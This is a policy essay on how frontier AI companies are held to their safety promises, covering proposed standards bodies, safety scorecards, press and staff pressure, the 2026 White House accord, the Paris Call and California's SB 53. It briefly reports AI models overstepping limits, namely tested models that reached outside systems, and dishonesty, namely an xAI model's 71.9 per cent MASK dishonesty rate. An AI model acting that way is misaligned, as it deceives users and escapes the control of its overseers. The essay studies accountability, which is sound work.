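On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would supply some of what is missing. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, described FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

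FINRA is a self-regulator with strong legal backing. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm generally can't carry on its business. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. This supervision also gives FINRA considerable protection from antitrust claims, which matters because King and Lenox cited antitrust law as one reason for the chemical association's weakness.

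The body Hassabis proposed would test models for dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity risks, and check whether users could get round their safeguards. It would cover open and closed models from the United States and abroad, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. It could slow the industry down if necessary, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. Hassabis said he hoped it would be working before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

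Dario Amodei wanted a stronger body than Hassabis did. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compared Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, because the regulator he proposed could block model releases from its first day. Hassabis's body would have federal oversight, but participation would be voluntary at first. The difference matters most in those early years, when a company could opt out if it disliked the body's verdict, which FINRA's members can't do.

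### What became of the proposal

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, the White House was already reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, Nguyen and her co-authors noted. Officials had drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the idea, according to a report by The Information that Li Jia of Wallstreetcn summarised in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The same report said the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

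Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei's public call for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on one (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). By 24 September they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and were planning to go ahead without government oversight.

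Li lists four planned tasks for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The last could be very useful. For example, critics could hold OpenAI to its promise of "sufficiently minimized" risks if a standards body had defined that phrase. Accredited auditors would also improve on the self-grading that Responsible Care relied on in the 1990s.

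SAFA looks much weaker on penalties and membership. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers have not been announced. Its founders had not settled who could or must join. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though its standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Unless that changes, SAFA would begin with three companies that already publish safety frameworks and have just volunteered for more scrutiny.

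Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA will be too powerful. Li reports concern that it could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, because the companies that run it would help decide which models count as "frontier". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects to developers setting the standards at all, arguing that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. INPO is a partial counterexample, since nuclear companies did write demanding standards for themselves. But the NRC was watching them, and a lax standard would have left each company exposed to the consequences of the others' accidents.

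SAFA may also struggle to make anyone act on its findings. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Somebody has to hear about a failed test, and the company has to be obliged to fix the problem. In nuclear power, INPO could take a failure to the chief executive, the board, the insurer and the regulator in turn. SAFA's founders have not said whom it would tell about a failed test.

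In late September the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it as of early December. They were considering several well-known people to run it, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on their list.

Even without a new law, staying out of SAFA could become expensive. Insurers could charge more to cover a developer that SAFA had not assessed, and large customers, including the government, could refuse to buy from one. Insurers and customers would have to make these decisions themselves, because an agreement among SAFA's members to cut off a rival would invite an antitrust suit. The nuclear insurer's rules had much the same effect on any company that might have preferred to stay out of INPO.

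## Public scrutiny by scorecards, the press and staff

Until the companies launch SAFA or something like it, academics, campaign groups, reporters and the companies' own staff will do most of the checking. They can publish what they find but can't fine a company or delay a model, so they depend on customers, recruits or legislators to care about the findings.

### From disclosure to change

Publicity makes a company keep a promise only if five things happen:

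1. Disclosure: the company, or somebody inside it, releases evidence of what it has done.
2. Measurement: somebody compares that evidence with the promise.
3. Attention: people who matter to the company hear about the result.
4. Cost: they react in a way that hurts, for example by cancelling a contract, turning down a job or calling for a law.
5. Change: the company decides that changing its conduct is cheaper than putting up with the cost.

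In the earlier formula for credible promises, the first three steps determine the chance that the public sees a breach, and the fourth is the loss the public then imposes. If each of the five steps worked 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work about one time in six.

The steps fail for different reasons. A company may keep its security arrangements secret, sometimes with good reason. A promise may be too vague to measure. A damning result may go unnoticed deep in a long report. People who do hear about it may object but keep using the product, because they chose it for its abilities, not its safety record. And a company under pressure can publish a better document or rewrite the promise without changing what it does.

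### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, for a total of 480 decisions. It used only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024.

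Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, so the scorers were only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises. For instance, the companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but nobody had said what would count as doing so.

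The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple came last with 13. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered all the risks listed in the commitments.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the weights were unprotected. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a detailed account of their security could help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

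Some of the high scores also mean little. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many got full credit because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any adequate step towards a promise and did not deduct points for conduct that undermined it.

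### Does the Frontier Model Forum make its members better?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, while the eight that signed that September averaged about 45. The gap was wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum, who averaged 74 per cent, and non-members, who averaged 41.

The comparisons by signing date and by Forum membership are almost the same, because the Forum's six members are the first seven signatories except Inflection. This makes it hard to use the scores to separate the effect of signing early from the effect of joining the Forum. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the average for the later signatories. That would be expected if membership mattered more than early signing, but it is evidence from only one company.

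Peer influence is possible because the Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments, and its members can learn from one another. Membership also earned points directly. Seven companies passed an indicator about belonging to a body that shares information on risks, mostly because they were in the Forum. But that indicator is one of 30 and is worth about 3 percentage points, much less than the 34-point gap.

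Selection explains the gap more easily. The Forum's entry conditions keep out companies that would score very badly. Its members are also large developers of the advanced models that the commitments covered, while some other signatories do little or no model development. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first signatories' businesses better.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months after its founders and had the lowest scores of the six, at 67 per cent each. This may be because the Forum had had less time to improve them, or because the keenest companies joined first. Scores from before and after each company joined would help to show which explanation is right, much as King and Lenox tracked the emissions of chemical factories over several years. Nobody has such scores for the Forum's members, so we can only guess at its influence, which is probably modest.

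### Grading nine companies

Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out about twice a year. Its stated aim is "creating reputational pressure" to meet higher standards. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

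Seven unpaid reviewers awarded the grades:

- Stuart Russell of Berkeley
- David Krueger of the University of Montreal
- Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal
- Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison
- Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China
- Robert Trager of Oxford
- Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Each reviewer then graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

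| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | No |
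| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | No |

The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

Anthropic's overall grade stayed the same after it replaced its central promise in February 2026. It had a C+ in the previous edition, in December 2025, and got another in July, along with the highest mark of any company for its safety framework. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the reviewers thought Anthropic still had the most detailed framework, and the overall grade averages six domains. But a customer who looked only at the ranking would not have learned of the retreat, while Axios readers would have seen it in the headline.

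### What the grades reward

Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that it is dangerous for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard for a company that gives the whole model away. But the reviewers also marked Mistral down for having no published safety framework and for poor results on safety benchmarks. A company that releases open weights can still write a framework and test its models before release. If anything, testing is more important for these models, because nobody can recall a model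 once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. Harsh reviewers would lower every company's grade but have little effect on the ranking. The choice of indicators is a better reason for suspicion. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether its leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risk. A company that sincerely thought these fears were exaggerated would therefore lose marks for its opinions.

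A more general problem is that both scorecards reward companies for publishing things. Suppose that one company follows 80 per cent of good safety practices but documents only half of those it follows, while another follows 50 per cent and documents them all. An outsider would score the first at 40 and the second at 50, ranking the less careful company higher. The first company could double its score by publishing what it already does, without becoming any safer.

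The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily tell poor practice from poor transparency, that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it did not grade spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Answering its survey is one of the 37 indicators. The five companies that answered took the top five places, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only a hundredth of a point.

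Rewarding disclosure is still useful because the rest of the chain depends on it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part of it. These reports would make the next scorecard much better, but a good score would still not prove that a company is safe.

### Do companies care about their grades?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said more than half of them had taken part, compared with almost none at first, and took this as a sign that they care.

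Participation rose but may have levelled off. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies answered the questionnaire for the winter 2025 edition. Five also answered in 2026, with Meta replacing xAI. Filling in a questionnaire takes little effort, and all four companies that had weakened their pledges completed it.

Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology companies on privacy and free expression since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She found that the 2018 index had helped social movements by giving them clear and newsworthy information. Scorecards may therefore work more by helping campaigners who already want to put pressure on a company than by embarrassing the company directly.

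### Two late documents

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an unusually clear test of public pressure, because anyone could see that a document was missing. The dates come mostly from PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development:

- 25 March 2025: Google let anyone use the model free of charge, with no information about safety tests.
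- 3 April: Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card (Google's term for a system card) because the release was "experimental".
- 9 April: Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw a breach of Google's promises to the US government and at the Seoul summit. Google would not say whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model.
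- 16 April: Google relabelled the model a "preview" and published a six-page card that did not mention outside testers.
- 28 April: Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them.
- Late June: Google published a longer report.

Press coverage may have led Google to publish the card sooner, since the card appeared a week after Fortune's article. But it also appeared on the day the model stopped being "experimental", so Google may have been following its own schedule.

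On 29 August, PauseAI published its open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), with 63 signatories from the British and devolved parliaments. They asked Google DeepMind, Hassabis's London-based company, to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models, and to name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, with dates.

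Google denied that it had broken any promise. It said that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks", including by the AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google then named some of the outside testers to TIME and said that the AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release. Reporters had been asking about the institute since April, so Google seems to have answered because of the letter or the prospect of an article about it.

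Google did better with its next major model. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, The Stack's launch-day coverage linked to a detailed safety report. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but credits them only to "third party evaluator(s)". The parliamentarians had secured prompt publication, at least for that model, but not the evaluators' names. The prompt publication may owe more to the European Union's new rules for general-purpose models than to their pressure.

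xAI missed a deadline that it had set itself. In a draft framework dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) said it planned to publish an updated version within three months. The final text is dated 20 August, 102 days late. The criticism of Grok 4 and the European rules are both possible reasons why it finally published.

About a week after publishing its framework, which set a 50 per cent limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a model card that reported a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, but the framework contained no such exception. xAI kept the model on sale even though it had disclosed both the limit and a result above it.

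xAI revised the framework again on 30 December 2025. In its opening section, xAI says that the document complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Critics had spent most of the year asking xAI for better documents, but the new text cites a law.

### What staff can reveal

Scorecards and press coverage are based mostly on what companies choose to publish. Staff know what companies leave out, but in 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise not to talk about it.

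In mid-May 2024 Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. According to the passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, these forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned.

Sam Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Another executive, Jason Kwon, said in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019, about five years earlier (Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*). On 23 May, within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity,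 and it released most of them from the ban on criticism (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)).

OpenAI's current employees had also been complaining, and its lawyers may have questioned whether the agreements were legal. But the timing leaves little doubt that the press coverage mattered.

On 4 June, a group of current and former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter to the whole industry. They asked for protection for staff who raise concerns about advanced AI, either internally or in public (The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024)). Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, credited OpenAI for dropping the exit terms but said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees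 want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

OpenAI partly met the request. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024) covers breaches of the company's own AI safety policies as well as of the law. OpenAI says the policy prohibits retaliation and protects the right to report to government agencies. The letter had also asked for staff to be free to go to the public, but the policy does not give them that freedom.

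The open letter was one of several pressures. OpenAI had introduced an anonymous hotline in April 2024, before Vox published anything. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who spoke to federal regulators and required them to waive their right to a whistleblower's reward (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, also wrote to Altman. The SEC complaint probably explains the section on government agencies better than the open letter does.

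Other companies were slow to follow. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that November, Anthropic and xAI said they had whistleblowing policies but kept them private. Anthropic published one in March 2026. OpenAI later revised its own, and the new version has separate sections on AI safety concerns. The Information noted that the revision followed similar steps by Anthropic, and that European and Californian law now require protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied against laws containing such protections. By the summer of 2026, they were still the only two of the nine companies in the index with a published policy.

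A published whistleblowing policy may not protect anyone. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, warns that a company's internal policy usually gives employees no right they could enforce in court. It also cites research that found more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This share may partly reflect how many people go to their managers first. The reviewers for the 2026 index thought Meta's policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

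### Why OpenAI gave way and xAI didn't

OpenAI had very little to lose by giving in over the exit agreements, because it was giving up a threat that, by its own account, it had never carried out. The agreements would have been almost impossible to defend once reporters had the documents, and the people OpenAI had angered were its own staff, whom it badly needed. xAI could ignore its loudest critics with little consequence because they were bloggers and employees of rival companies.

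Google's case falls somewhere in between, since it published a safety report on launch day but mostly avoided naming outside testers. Publishing on launch day takes some planning, whereas naming testers invites awkward questions about when they got the model and what they found.

Publicity has been effective at getting companies to publish documents and drop indefensible contract terms, but there is no clear case in which it alone made a company hold back a model. Restoring a promise to pause would be a much bigger concession, because it could cost a company months of sales. None of the four companies criticised in July 2026 appears to have done it.

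### Resigning in protest

An employee who resigns gives up a salary and often much more. That sacrifice makes a public resignation more believable than an anonymous complaint.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then rose sharply, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. This was his personal estimate, not the company's reply. He and Coxon seemed to disagree more about whether to keep working at Anthropic than about the danger.

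By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, which gives some support to its claim that it slows down when needed.

Robinson's departure is particularly relevant to scorecards because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders use to grade the company and which the Future of Life Institute has to assume are truthful. His complaint about culture doesn't show that any report was wrong, but no scorecard built from published documents could have detected what he was complaining about.

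It is hard to tell what the two resignations achieved. That autumn both companies promised outside assessors more access and joined the White House pledge, which looks like a response. But they were also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before mid-September. The resignations probably made it harder for the companies to do nothing, but can't be credited with everything that followed.

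### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

One argument for leaving is that these employees lend a company their skill and good name but have little control over what it does. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written after the 2024 open letter, described a cycle at technology companies. Executives support a safety team for a while, then lose enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows, and gradually cut its budget. Some of its members speak out. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that safety is now everybody's responsibility. Employees who expect this cycle have little reason to stay until their team is dissolved.

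One argument for staying rather than resigning is that only insiders can see many of the problems, such as Anthropic's testing lapses in 2024. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly, perhaps within a few months, because companies release new models so often. Somebody else will also fill the vacancy, and if the replacement cares less about safety, the resignation will have produced one news story and left the safety team worse run.

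Whether concerned staff should stay at a lab depends largely on whether managers listen to them. OpenAI reportedly responded to staff fears about its safety strategies, which supports staying, but it also reportedly neglected their security warnings before the Hugging Face breach, which is a reason to leave or at least tell someone outside the company.

The number of researchers who resign also matters, because a large company can replace one fairly easily but would struggle to replace 50 who left in the same month. Bengio's advice is therefore more persuasive when addressed to everyone at once than to one person deciding alone. But once they had all left, they could no longer put pressure on the company by threatening to resign.

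Staff could instead agree in advance to leave together if their company broke a particular promise, for example by releasing a model before finishing its tests. The threat would give the company a reason not to break the promise, and the employees would keep their access in the meantime. Google's staff came close to this in 2018, when their protests inside the company won the pledge on weapons, which Google kept for nearly seven years.

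## Pressure from governments, from pledges to law

Staff, reporters and rivals can embarrass a company, but only a government can fine it or order its product off the market. Governments have used those powers sparingly on frontier AI developers. They have mostly collected pledges and made private requests, though California, New York and the European Union now also have laws on safety frameworks.

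### The "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

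1. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
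4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord's language on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models being tested had reached outside systems. The companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps in the accord, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

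The accord is also weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments on the most important point, because it doesn't ask companies to define a level of risk at which they would hold a model back. A company could therefore release a dangerous model without violating the accord, even after an auditor had confirmed that every control works and the board had read the report.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. He also called it "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Earlier the same day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", because he saw AI as a race with China that the United States was winning. Duball reported that he also told reporters it was very hard to have somebody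 come in to examine such complex models. A solemn promise allowed him to respond to public fears about AI without restricting the industry.

A moral obligation can be part of accountability, but somebody has to be able to ask whether the company has met it. Trump said he would name an overseer and a committee of about ten people. Within a week he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This seems to be the form the promised overseer took. The force has four named leaders and no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it can ask a company for an explanation but has no legal power of its own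 to require one.

Opinions of the accord depended mostly on what people thought the alternative was. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left questions open. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm to the public.

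### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, France and five other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both documents.

| | Joint Commitment | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
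| Outside checks | An external auditor or evaluator | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Deadlines | None in the text | None |
| Penalty | None | None |

The list of signatories comes from Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, which also reports that four civil-society groups signed and others may still join. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, the signatories accept that no state or company can manage all the risks alone.

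The companies promised to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems and to share alerts about serious incidents, but the declaration sets no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

The list of companies supports CeSIA's complaint. Among the signatories, Synthesia makes AI video and Black Forest Labs makes image models, so promises about frontier models require little of them. Mistral also signed, although it had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it F in July. Google, Meta and xAI, which all train frontier models, did not sign. One advantage of the Paris Call over the American accord is that it doesn't depend on a single president's interest in it. Six governments can ask the companies what they have done, although neither Anthropic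 nor OpenAI is based in any of those six countries.

### Pledges and the threat of regulation

The usual reason to expect companies to keep pledges like these is the threat of regulation. According to this argument, the government will legislate if voluntary measures fail, and companies would rather keep their pledges, which they helped to write, than obey a law.

Suppose, for illustration, that a law would cost a company 200 and has a 50 per cent chance of passing without a pledge. If a pledge reduces that chance to 20 per cent, it saves the company an expected 60, so the company will sign any pledge that costs less than that. If a public breach would push the chance back up to 50 per cent, it would cost the company an expected 60, so the threat of the law gives the company a reason to comply as well as to sign.

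If the law never had more than a 5 per cent chance of passing, neither making a pledge nor keeping it could save the company more than 10. Trump lowered that chance on 29 September by ruling out restrictions on the same day he collected the signatures.

A pledge that calms legislators can stay credible if the threat of a law can return. Critics say such pledges are self-defeating because they remove the threat that made them credible. In the example, however, the pledge works because the chance of a law falls when companies sign and rises again when they cheat. This depends on how quickly legislators can notice a breach and respond. If Congress needs two years to pass a bill, a company that breaks its promise today can sell its model for two years before the bill passes.

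Congress may need much longer than that. Duball reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said technology had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete. The accord's text contains only a very mild threat of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described this as a vague reference that leaves open a tougher regime. Basu also reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

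#### Have pledges prevented laws?

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments intended them to last until regulation arrived. A year later, when Apple became the sixteenth signatory, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) called them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", a phrase that suggests permanence. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law to replace them, and the administration had collected another set of pledges.

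The pledges may have contributed to this by giving politicians something to cite. But a divided Congress and a president opposed to regulation would probably have produced the same result without them.

California, New York and the European Union all passed laws after frontier-AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments. These pledges seem to have influenced what the laws require more than whether they passed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits of the largest models and let the state sue over severe harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Most of the leading developers had such a framework by then.

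Federal policy may have followed a similar course in the spring of 2026. In May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed this in a statement as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). But the executive order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme.

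#### Companies that ask for regulation

The threat of regulation also assumes that companies would dislike the law. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared what five companies have asked for:

- Anthropic wants a new agency that can test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe.
- Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a new regulator should license the most powerful models and the data centres that train them.
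- Google proposes an industry-funded body, supervised by the government, to which developers would certify their own models before a major release.
- OpenAI wants the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation to become the government's main tester, but doesn't address whether it should be able to stop a release.
- Meta rejects review before release and argues that a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead.

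Given these positions, the prospect of a federal regulator should worry Meta much more than Anthropic, and so should put more pressure on Meta to keep its promises. But a company can ask for one law because it fears another. Anthropic opposes a federal law that would override state laws unless it is at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal, while Google hasn't taken an explicit position on this. The differences between the proposals also make it harder for any of them to pass, because a legislator who wants the industry's agreement can't get it.

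In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) observed that a company could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but that the companies' proposals for doing so depend on collaboration and, to some extent, regulation. A company risks little by calling for a law while the president is promising not to sign one.

### Private requests

Governments can change what a company does without passing a law. In 2026, requests from the US government limited early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

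A company has good reasons to agree to such a request. The government buys AI services, decides what companies may export and holds intelligence about attackers that the companies lack. Officials can move from requests to orders, as they did in June when they used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market, so refusing a request can carry a penalty even if nobody mentions one. Officials may see the model before release and can then delay it, so both the chance of detection and the possible loss are high in the earlier formula for a credible promise.

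Speed is the main argument for working this way. The June order allows the government up to 30 days of access to a model, and a legislature can do very little in 30 days. Officials can also discuss weapons and security flaws that nobody should describe in public.

The disadvantage is that outsiders don't know what the company had to do. Officials completed the framework for the testing scheme in August but have not published it. If a company releases a model after a government review, the public can't tell whether officials found nothing wrong, found something and accepted it, or ran out of time. A company that officials treat unfairly also has no published rule to cite.

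Private requests from officials also make it harder to judge the companies' own promises. If OpenAI gives a new model to only a few customers at first, it could be following its *Preparedness Framework* or complying with a private request. Outsiders may therefore credit the framework for restraint it did not cause.

According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta has proposed going further by giving the government partly trained models and technical staff while training is still under way. Officials could then spot a danger much earlier than they could by reviewing a finished model. Meta would answer to the government in some detail, but the proposal doesn't mention external audits and contains little on public reporting, so voters would have to trust both Meta and the government.

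### How a law makes a framework enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, turns a company's published policy into a legal duty in four steps:

1. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.
2. It has to follow the framework it has published.
3. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following it.
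4. If it changes the framework significantly, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

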